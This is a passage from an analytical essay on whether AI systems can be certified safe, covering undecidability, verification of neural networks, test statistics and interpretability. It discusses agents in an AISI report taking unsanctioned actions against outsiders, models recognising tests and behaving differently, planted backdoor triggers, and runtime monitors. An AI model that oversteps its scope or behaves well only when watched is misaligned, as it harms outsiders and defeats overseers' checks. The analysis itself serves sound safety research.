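A general assistant can also be hard to classify. Once developers stop training a language model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed, and it reads a limited amount of text at a time. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and an algorithm could in principle settle any question about the model's answers. But a model that can write files and read them back could in principle carry out a computation of any length, limited only by its storage. Giving a model access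 to files would therefore change it from narrow to general by the first definition, even if it still did the same work.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks making systems finite, as Melo and colleagues proposed, does not solve the problem. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that people can check one finite system, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Again, the theorem only rules out an algorithm that works for every statement, and a developer needs to prove just one. The developer of the reminder program may well be able to prove that it works for any number of medicines and any size of memory.

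### Systems that change themselves

The preprint's main theorem is about systems that rewrite their own code. An update rule, Φ, takes the code of one version, x, and produces the code of the next, Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every program x, whether the update preserves its safety status:

x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe

where ⇔ means that the two statements are both true or both false. He proves that no algorithm can do this if three conditions hold:

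- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the current one, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does the version that follows it.
- At least one safe version has an unsafe successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the update. The first condition makes "keeps its safety status" a semantic property. The property is also non-trivial, since the program with no output keeps its status and the safe version with an unsafe successor does not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has this property. The second condition excludes prohibitions that a program with no output obeys, such as the rule against leaking records, but a similar proof covers them.

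Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if people know the current one is. If so, lasting certification would be possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

This does not follow from the theorem, as one of his own examples illustrates. In it, a program has the required property if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes its outputs for every input except 0. The next version therefore never has the property, so anyone who knows that the current version has it can predict that the next one won't. The undecidable question is whether the current version has the property.

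A different update rule does support a weaker claim. Suppose an assistant obeys the rule about patients' records and stores a program T without running it, but its next version will behave like Leak, running T and then breaking the rule. The next version will break the rule only if T halts, so an algorithm that could always predict whether it will do so would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So for some update rules, no algorithm can tell, for every safe version, whether the next will be safe. The same problem would arise with a narrow system, such as a thermostat whose next version ran T and then turned the heating up to 60 degrees.

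A certified system can also keep changing. Suppose the assistant can install an update only if a sound verifier approves it, and no update can alter the verifier or the installation process. The verifier approves only versions that check every address before sending data. The first version obeys the records rule, and so does every later one, because the verifier had to approve it. The assistant could still learn new subjects, such as Welsh or contract law.

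Under this arrangement, the verifier will reject some harmless updates, including improvements that nobody can prove safe. If updates could replace the verifier, the old verifier would have to establish that the new one was sound. This would be difficult because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the verifier fixed.

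Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. He also discusses halting the system after each change until a verifier has checked it, which makes the system temporarily unavailable. An operator could often avoid the interruption by running the previous version while the verifier checks the new one.

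Gumbau Mezquita shows that every version of a system could pass all its tests and still be unsafe. If testers number the possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and try inputs 0 to t on version t, each version could behave properly on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others. He extends this result to any method that approves a system if it behaves correctly on every input in a finite set chosen by a known plan.

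His claim that every verifier that finishes must work this way is too broad. The verifier that looks for address checks reads the code instead, so its verdict covers untested inputs.

### An open range of tasks

The breadth of general AI is a better reason to expect a difference. The rule "Never suggest more than the maximum dose on the label" might suit a program that advises patients at home. A general assistant could get a question about the same drug from a hospice nurse, a vet treating a horse or a novelist planning a poisoning. The rule would be wrong for some of them, and no one writing it could list everyone who might ask. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) also finds it hard to see how specifying an AI system's decisions beforehand could stop it from mistreating people, given that AI is general-purpose and one system may face so many situations.

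Testing is also less informative for general AI. If users start asking an assistant for help with their divorces, a failure rate measured on last month's conversations may no longer apply. The designers of the reminder program, by contrast, know every kind of event it will have to handle.

If designers can't write down the right conduct in advance, a machine might learn it. Tubert (2018), in *Ethical Machines?*, describes a dilemma in which people must either codify ethics as a set of rules or accept that a learning machine will make ethical mistakes.

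Machines with fixed rules adapt badly. A basic chatbot fails when somebody words a question in a way its programmer did not expect. Learning machines adapt better, but they can surprise people. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing simulated games, plays in a style that one of its creators called "almost alien". People may enjoy such surprises in chess but would not want them in ethics. Learning machines can also acquire human prejudices. When Google Translate translated Turkish sentences that did not specify sex, it rendered doctors as men and nurses as women.

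Children learn ethics partly by making mistakes. Their parents teach them not to lie, and later they learn that a lie may save a life. Tubert doubts that people would give machines the same freedom. Societies imprison criminals but do not usually recondition their minds, because people value the freedom to choose even when someone chooses badly. Few people value a robot's freedom in this way. Uber, for example, withdrew its self-driving cars from several test cities after one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Tubert suggests that codifying ethics may be better, but she thinks people are nowhere near able to do it.

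A partial solution is to let a system learn while putting fixed limits on some of its actions. Tubert objects that ethical rules are hard to program. That is true of "Do not deceive anyone", but it is much easier to program a rule that blocks payments above £1,000 unless a person has approved them.

Developers could also let a machine make its mistakes in simulation, where the mistakes harm nobody. This worked for AlphaZero because the rules of chess determine who has won. Developers could simulate a patient who receives advice, but somebody would still have to decide which advice was bad.

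There is also good reason to tolerate fewer mistakes from a widely used machine than from a person, because millions of people may be exposed to the same fault, whereas a careless doctor endangers only her own patients.

However, the range of a system's tasks does not perfectly separate easy cases from hard ones. A self-driving car has a single task, but it may meet a child in a cardboard robot costume or a sofa in the middle of a motorway. A bank could use a general model only to sort letters into five folders. The model's knowledge would be unchanged, but if the software around it accepted only a choice of folder, the model could do nothing worse than misfile a letter. Assurance may therefore depend more on what a system can affect than on how much knowledge it contains.

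### Does ethics require a mind?

Like Passamonti, Sparrow denies that machines can be moral, but he argues from the nature of ethics rather than from computability. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and the father's organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

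Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow, though nobody would object if Adam used an app to calculate his mortgage payments or took a mechanic's advice about his car. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference this way: an ethical dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Anybody could calculate the mortgage payments for Adam, but if he later regrets the decision about his father, he will feel remorse for what he decided, not for the app's reasoning.

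Moral advice also carries more weight from some people than from others, partly because of how they have lived, and a machine has no such life. Machines cannot feel remorse either, so Sparrow thinks no ethical decision can be a machine's own in the way that Adam's is his. He adds that no amount of output could settle whether a machine's apparent remorse matched its internal state. We usually see other people's emotions in their faces and do not have to infer them from evidence.

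If a system must be able to feel remorse to be ethical, and Sparrow is right that machines cannot feel it, a certifier could reject every AI system without examining it. But the reminder program and the general assistant would both fail, so this standard cannot explain why one is harder to assure than the other.

Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show more or less respect for people. A bank can therefore still investigate whether its AI agent will deceive customers. Institutions often judge people by their conduct too. A hospital hiring a surgeon relies heavily on her record and references, because people can seem sincere when they aren't.

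A machine without understanding may go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and this risk is greater for general AI because it encounters more of them. Evaluators could test the machine in such situations and also examine its internal workings, which provide evidence beyond its output.

The argument has clearer consequences for responsibility. Sparrow holds that if a machine cannot be responsible for its decisions, its designers or users are, even in situations they could not anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high enough. The reason is stronger for general AI, because its designers and users can anticipate less of what it will do.

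### Could generality make a system more ethical?

Some authors think general AI could have an advantage in assurance because it can reason. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, starts from limits that apply to every agent. For example, no agent can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and even if it can modify its own code. Kornai hopes to show that a moral principle binds all rational agents just as firmly.

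The principle comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those affected by their actions, as well as their own. Gewirth claimed that an agent who denies this contradicts itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore consider that purpose good, by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
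4. I must therefore consider my freedom and well-being necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has it.

Kornai thinks any general AI would act on purposes and reason about them, so it would have to accept the argument's first step and then the rest. The argument does not apply to a thermostat, which has no purposes of its own.

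Many philosophers are unconvinced by Gewirth's argument. Kornai cites E. J. Bond, who complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to a logical error, and Kai Nielsen, who thought the argument had to be wrong and that the task was to find where. Kornai wanted a formal proof that a computer could check.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, produced one with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step. A standard laptop can verify the whole argument in under a second. To make it valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth had left out or worded differently:

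- If something is possible, then it ought to be so on condition that an agent necessarily considers it good.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is not actually possible.
- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible.

They also needed a special notion of necessity, under which a sentence is necessary if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is a standard example.

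The computer has checked that the conclusion follows from these premises, but people still have to decide whether to accept them. The first premise is the most controversial. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formal language, "ought" is not relative to any agent, so the premise leads from "I necessarily value my freedom" to "my freedom ought to exist". The proof then turns this into an obligation on everyone else. A ruthless agent could agree that it has reason to protect its own freedom but deny that anyone else has a duty to respect it.

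The premise about interference is also odd because it works in both directions, so if an earthquake made someone's well-being impossible, the premise would imply that some individual had interfered with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not set out to defend Gewirth's theory, and they note that their work's merits do not depend on Kornai's proposal.

Even if every premise is true, an AI would have to recognise humans as agents with purposes. Kornai raises this problem himself, comparing it to how people poison termites without a second thought. One premise of the formal version implies that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is an agent from everyone else's. This resolves the problem within the logic, but it does not help a machine recognise an agent from camera images.

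Kornai also admits that an AI might refuse to be rational, or might act against its own conclusions, as people do when they eat a slice of cheesecake they know they shouldn't. The comparison with geometry fails here, because an agent can violate someone's rights even if doing so is inconsistent, whereas no agent can square the circle. Proving that an AI would contradict itself by harming people therefore doesn't prove that it won't harm them.

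His answer is that more rational systems will restrain or outcompete the others. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) develop this idea in *Safety without alignment*. They expect alignment with human values to fade as AI systems evolve, but they think rationality can only increase, because more rational systems would have an advantage. They propose experiments in an isolated environment where an AI can operate only theorem provers, and acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan.

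Competition may well favour systems that reason better, but it need not favour those that act on moral conclusions. An AI that understood Gewirth's argument but ignored it whenever cheating was to its advantage could do better than one that followed it. Kornai hoped for a further theorem that any system of logic that outperforms one that proves Gewirth's principle must also prove the principle. Even that theorem would not show that a system able to prove the principle would act on it.

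Bostrom (2012) defends the opposite view in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. An extremely intelligent AI could therefore understand Gewirth's argument perfectly and still care only about making paper clips. Kornai replies that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, overrides the thesis for any AI able to understand the argument. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, makes a related objection. If moral truths are self-motivating, so that whoever grasps them wants to act on them, a large share of the combinations Bostrom allows would be impossible.

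The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not show that any particular AI will have bad goals. But if an intelligent system can have bad goals, no one can infer that a system is ethical because it is intelligent. A programmer could write a system that works out what Gewirth's principle requires and then does the opposite. A defender of Gewirth might say that this system is not fully rational, but a developer would then have to verify that a system is rational in this demanding sense, which seems no easier than verifying that it respects people's rights.

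General ability could still improve a system's conduct. A general assistant might read in a doctor's letter that she had stopped a drug, whereas the reminder program would keep following its outdated schedule. The assistant could therefore make fewer harmful mistakes than the narrow program, even though its developers could prove less about it.

### Which features make assurance harder

General AI is often harder to assure because several features tend to occur together. The table separates them.

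| System | Open range of tasks | Changes itself | Surroundings hard to model | What developers could establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminder program | No | No | No | A proof that it shows the right messages, if the schedule and clock are correct |
| Chess program that keeps learning | No | Yes | No | A proof that it makes only legal moves, however its play changes |
| Self-driving car with fixed software | No | No | Yes | Proofs about its choices, and measured error rates for its sensors |
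| General model that only sorts letters | No | No | Yes | A proof that it can only file letters, and a measured error rate |
| General agent with tools that updates its own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proofs about particular actions, and tests of the rest |

It is hard to write a specification for a system with an open-ended range of tasks. If a system can modify itself, a proof about today's version may not apply to tomorrow's unless something checks each update. Any proof that relies on assumptions about the system's surroundings is weaker when those surroundings are hard to model, which is why self-driving cars are difficult to assure even though they are narrow AI.

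Only the first of these features is part of what "general AI" means. A general system can have fixed weights, and its operator can restrict it to a setting that engineers understand well. But if the operator lets it take on any task, nobody can specify the right conduct for every task in advance. In that respect general AI is harder to assure in principle, and faster computers or better proof methods would not change that.

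The operator can reduce even this difficulty by limiting what the system may do. A bank could restrict its agent to moving money between a customer's own accounts, freeze its weights and require approval for every update. Developers could then prove much the same about its transfers as about a narrow program's. If the bank also wanted the agent to advise customers on their debts, it would need a standard for good advice and evidence that the agent met that standard with customers whose circumstances nobody had foreseen.

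## How much checking would be needed where an answer exists?

If the bank's agent has fixed weights, limited memory and a limit on how much text it reads at a time, it is a finite-state system, so undecidability doesn't rule out checking it. The bank still needs to know whether a computer could finish the check this century and, if not, how much a check that takes less computation would reveal.

### P, NP and PSPACE

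Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is in the class P if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Comparing a log of n messages with a schedule is in P.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in the time allowed for P. An example is whether a hospital can draw up a rota for 50 nurses that respects every rule about rest and skills. Anyone can check a proposed rota quickly, but finding one that works may mean searching through an enormous number of bad ones. Computer scientists call the hardest problems in NP "NP-complete". A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

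PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of them involve planning against an opponent or under uncertainty, where a good first move has to allow for every possible response, every reply to that response, and so on. The hardest problems in PSPACE, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones and probably harder.

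The classes describe the worst case as n grows, so they are only a rough guide to practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps puts its problem in P but is too slow to use, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps is fast enough for choosing among five treatments.

### The cost of working out what is right

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how much computation a machine would need to apply different moral theories. He begins with consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their outcomes. To simplify the problem, he first assumes that the machine can look up how good the outcome of any plan would be.

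With n possible actions, the machine can find the best single action in about n steps. But actions interact. Two drugs that each help a patient may kill her when combined, so the machine has to consider all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or about a million for 20 actions. If order also matters, 20 actions give about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans, and a computer that evaluated a billion a second would need about 210 years. A real machine also can't look up outcomes. When it sees only part of the situation, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if it plans a fixed number of steps ahead and undecidable if it has to consider an endless future.

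Rules can take much less computation to check. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to check whether a given plan is morally permissible. When the standard concerns the actions themselves, as in a ban on lying, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Under utilitarianism, the same check is PSPACE-complete. This comparison matters more for assurance than the difficulty of finding the best plan, because a verifier only has to check a plan.

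This reduction in checking depends on the actions already being labelled as lies or not. Stenseke gives a similar example with a version of the golden rule that requires an agent to respect the preferences of everyone affected. For two possible actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, the check takes 80 billion steps, which an ordinary computer could finish in a couple of minutes. That estimate leaves out the time needed to collect the preferences, which would be longer.

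Virtue ethics, which judges a person's character rather than single acts or outcomes, is harder to turn into a computation. Stenseke focuses on one part of it, learning from experience. A machine that has learned to recognise courage may do so almost instantly, so most of the resources go into training, and he measures these partly by the number of examples the machine needs. He notes that some distributions of training data are arbitrarily bad for learning.

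A standard result from learning theory shows what good data would allow. Suppose a machine chooses one of H candidate definitions of courage because it fits all n of its examples. If the examples are correctly labelled and come at random from the cases it will face later, its error rate will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate definitions, a manageable 7,200 or so examples are enough to give a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%. The two conditions are harder to meet, because people disagree about which acts are courageous and nobody can sample future cases.

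Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Machines have to trade optimality against efficiency and aim for the best decision they can reach with the time, memory and knowledge they have. The conclusion follows if "perfect" means always finding the exact optimum, but few people ask that of anyone. As he notes, consequentialists such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill offered their principle as a standard for judging actions and did not expect people to calculate with it before each one. A doctor who picks the best of the five treatments she had time to consider has not acted wrongly just because a sixth would have been better.

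If a specification accepts less than the optimum, its writer has to say how far from the best is still acceptable. For some of the problems Stenseke surveys, even finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the best one is intractable. A regulator who wants a checkable rule is therefore better off with "never send records to an unapproved address" than with "do whatever is best for the patient", even if everyone agrees on what "best" means.

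### Proving things about a trained network

The behaviour of a trained network depends on its weights, which nobody wrote by hand. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to get a total x, and outputs x if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this unit a ReLU and write its output as max(0, x).

A tiny invented network shows how a verifier works. It turns a sensor reading x, between 0 and 2, into a dose:

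dose = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The specification requires that the dose never exceed 1. A verifier might first estimate each part separately. The first part is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the dose is at most 2, which is too weak to prove the specification. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the dose equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1, the dose is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. Both cases meet the specification, so the proof is complete.

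Every unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by finding estimates tight enough to settle many cases at once, but no known method can always do this. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete.

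An annual competition for verifiers includes a set of networks that illustrates why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how its designer turned logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether somebody can set a row of switches so as to satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A is on, B is off or C is on". With 1 for on and 0 for off, a single unit can test that condition by computing

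max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Further units detect any switch that is neither fully on nor fully off. The total is zero for some input only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve these puzzles fast, and they are NP-complete.

Some networks can be checked quickly even though the general problem is NP-complete. The winner of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), within time limits that were often a few minutes or less. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Some of the questions concern 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original checks on these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

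These networks are very small by the standards of language models.

| Network | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | Sorts sentences into two classes | About 4,000 |
| Collision-avoidance network | Tells an aircraft which way to turn | About 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | Label small images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGG-16 | Labels photographs | 138 million |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for comparison | Writes text | 175 billion |

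GPT-3 has more than 1,200 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition, and some later models are larger still. Like other language models, GPT-3 is a transformer, and it is about 2.3 million times the size of the largest vision transformer in the table. The researchers who supplied those vision transformers had made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

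The questions are also much simpler than ethical ones. Most are about whether a small change to the input, such as slightly altering the brightness of an image, can change the network's answer. The sentence classifier comes closest to ethics. One version deals with people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another with medical queries where bad advice could do harm. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for a region of inputs around a sentence, including various rewordings of it. But the inputs are lists of 30 numbers that a separate language model derives from the sentences, and the proof does not cover that model. A patient's question may also fall outside the region if she words it in a new way.

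Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks that label small photographs, both trained so that tiny changes to the pixels should not affect the label. The wider network correctly labelled 85.4% of the unaltered photographs and the narrower one 83.5%. But the verifier could prove the label correct under every permitted change for only 60.3% of photographs with the wider network, compared with 66.0% with the narrower one. With the wider network, the verifier ran out of time on 14% of photographs, even though it had more than a quarter of an hour for each.

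Verifiers also give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and an unfinished tool gave 955. The runner-up gave none, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope to eventually require every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

### What a clean test record is worth

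Where proof is out of reach, developers rely on tests. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is why the earlier bound of 1 in 1,000 needed 3,000 trials. The next table shows how many trials tighter bounds would need, and how many failures they would still allow in an assistant that people use 100 million times a day.

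| Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without a failure | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every ten days |

The last column gives upper bounds rather than forecasts, since the true failure rate may be far lower. But a developer who has run three million trials without a failure still cannot rule out 100 failures a day. That would matter little if the failures were tactless answers, but it would be a catastrophe if the system were persuading people to stop taking their insulin.

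Someone also has to check each trial for violations. At one minute each, checking three million conversations would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use another AI model as the judge. If the judge misses a tenth of violations at random, the bound rises slightly, from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But if it always misses one kind of manipulation, the tests provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs, however many are run.

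The trials must also be independent. Asking 3,000 questions a thousand times each gives three million trials, but a fault that occurs only on some other question will never appear. When the developer releases a new model, the count starts again from zero, unless there is reason to think the new model behaves like the old one.

### Ten runs out of 122

When tests find failures, the same reasoning gives a range for the failure rate instead of only an upper limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such failures in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI stopped the tests and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

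Ten bad runs out of 122 is a failure rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent and all had the same underlying failure rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 4% to 15%. Ten or more bad runs would be very unlikely if the rate were below 4%, and ten or fewer would be very unlikely if it were above 15%.

But the rate of bad runs differed between models. Nine of the ten bad runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no bad runs in a combined 44 runs.

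| Model | Bad runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | About 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | About 0.1% to 15% |
| All seven models together | 10 of 122 | 8% | About 4% to 15% |

The pooled figure of 8% therefore does not describe any of the models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the figure would probably have been higher, even though every model would have behaved the same.

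Conditions also varied between runs. In some, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to transgress, though some agents did so even with correct instructions. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online. Connected runs provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so even the intervals for single models are too narrow.

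These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. To measure what the models could do at their most capable, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

The result is much stronger as evidence against the universal claim that such models never act against outsiders without being told to. It provides ten counterexamples, and one would be enough to refute the claim, however the cases were sampled.

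### When use drifts away from the tests

The 3/n bound holds only for the mix of situations that the trials came from, and that mix changes as people find new uses for a general assistant. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, but in 1 of every 100 about medicines in pregnancy. If 0.1% of conversations are about that subject, the overall rate is 1.1 in 10,000. If the assistant becomes popular with pregnant women and the share rises to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, even though the model has not changed and the original tests were accurate when the developer ran them.

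Chatham House, a British policy institute, raised the same concern when the European Union's AI law was still a proposal. It pointed out that data can only capture past patterns, and that a dataset free of evident bias may stop representing a population as the population changes. It also doubted that any finite amount of testing could find all the ways a system might fail, whether on its own or through misuse.

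Chatham House concluded from this that reliability and predictability "cannot be technologically assured". That is true if assurance means a guarantee for an open environment, but it is too strong as a general statement. The developer in the example could count conversations by subject every week, notice the rise in questions about pregnancy, and test that subject more heavily. This monitoring cannot catch a new use in time if it does harm on its first day.

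### Models that recognise a test

Drift happens by accident, but a model may also behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect laboratory tests. A language model may be able to detect tests without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how people test language models.

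Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by showing models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asking which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. More capable models have appeared since, so the score is probably out of date. AISI could not establish how far the agents in the 2026 incident believed they were in a fictional scenario, and described the evidence as mixed.

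Recognition can weaken a test result drastically. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of n trials. Only the other trials say anything about its conduct in real use, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If the model recognises 99% of three million trials as tests, the bound rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Developers do not know what share of the trials the model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

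The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because an agent that takes the real world for a test might do things to real people that it would not otherwise do. Telling a model more often that it is in a test, or training it on more artificial scenarios, could make this mistake more common.

One way to make a test look exactly like real use is to give the model requests from past users, with their permission. This works well for advice but less well for an agent that acts over many steps, because the testers have to simulate every website and colleague the agent deals with, and any flaw in the simulation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

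### Endlessly many hypotheses

Arvan, whose trilemma concerned the meaning of moral terms, makes a more radical objection to testing in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" are Fool's Errands* (2024). He argues that the evidence about a language model's values will always be finite, and that finite evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. A model that has learned to be honest only until some untested condition arises would get the same test results as a model that has learned to be honest.

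It is easy to construct many such hypotheses. For example, a model might deceive users only when a message contains one particular 20-digit number. Each of the 10²⁰ possible numbers gives a different hypothesis, so three million tests, each with a different number, would rule out almost none of them. The Goodman agent, which failed on dates after 1999, is a simpler example.

The usual reply is that all induction has this problem. The fact that bridges have stood so far is compatible with their all collapsing next week, and a surgeon's excellent record is compatible with her starting to kill patients after her thousandth operation. People cross bridges and have operations anyway, and it would be unreasonable to demand more of AI than of everything else. If the argument shows that nobody can know what a language model values, it seems to show the same about a surgeon.

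The reply answers the general argument, but a narrower worry remains. People dismiss the hypothesis about next Tuesday because they know how steel behaves, and nothing about steel depends on the day of the week. They trust the surgeon partly because they know a lot about human beings. Researchers know much less about trained networks, and some of what they do know makes conditional behaviour more plausible. In a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

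The experiment shows that a network can easily hold a rule of this kind, but not that ordinary training produces such models, because the researchers put the fault there on purpose. Training might also favour one condition in particular, that of being tested, because rewarding good conduct in tests rewards a model that behaves well only in tests as much as one that always behaves well. The hypothesis that a model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking therefore deserves more attention than the one about the 20-digit number, although the same results fit both.

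### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour, could help decide between hypotheses that no practical test can separate. If a model behaves differently in 2024, something inside it must respond to the date. Other researchers at Anthropic examined the models that insert flaws in this way and found that a simple statistical measure of their internal activity predicted, with very few errors, when they were about to misbehave.

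A rough calculation shows how valuable such a measure could be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden fault of this kind. Ordinary tests that never trigger the fault leave that chance at 1%, however many the developer runs. Now suppose a measure detects 95% of such faults and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls to about 1 in 1,900. The 95% figure is the weak point, because researchers can measure it only on faults they know about, mostly ones they planted, and faults that arise by themselves may look different.

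Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity and see how its behavior changes. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test. The company's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with this belief, and in some of the tests the model then misbehaved more often. This gave them some evidence of how the model might act when it did not suspect a test, which its ordinary test scores could not provide. That evidence depends on whether they suppressed the right activity.

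Arvan thinks interpretability faces the same difficulty as testing, since researchers can only examine a model's workings under a finite number of conditions. But a network differs from most things people reason about by induction, because the developer has all of its weights, and these, together with the software that runs them, determine its response to every possible input. A developer who cannot tell whether a model has a hidden trigger therefore has the necessary data but, like a verifier, lacks a fast enough way to work out what the data imply.

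For some networks there may be no such way. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a trigger that nobody can detect in any practical amount of time, even with full access to the weights. Their proof requires a person who knows the cryptography and hides the trigger deliberately, so a fault that training produces by accident may be much easier to find. A bank that buys a model from a supplier it does not trust is in a worse position, and would do better to limit what the model can reach than to search it for triggers.

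## Can narrow systems detect ethical violations by more general ones?

A runtime monitor checks another system's actions as they happen, so unlike a proof about that system, it does not have to cover everything the system might ever do. For example, when the bank's payment agent tries to send a file to an outside address, the monitor can look up the address on a list without predicting what the agent will do tomorrow or what it would have done for a different customer.

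Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's impossibility results for robots do not rule out narrow systems detecting ethical violations by more general ones. In their model, an observer detects a problem by disagreeing with something a robot has done. They assume that the observer can recognise a bad action, and their proofs concern actions that have not happened yet.

A narrow system can plausibly detect a more general system's violations of some ethical rules, but this is doubtful for others. A small program can recognise an unapproved address, but recognising manipulation may take nearly as much understanding as the monitored system has.

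### AI guardians

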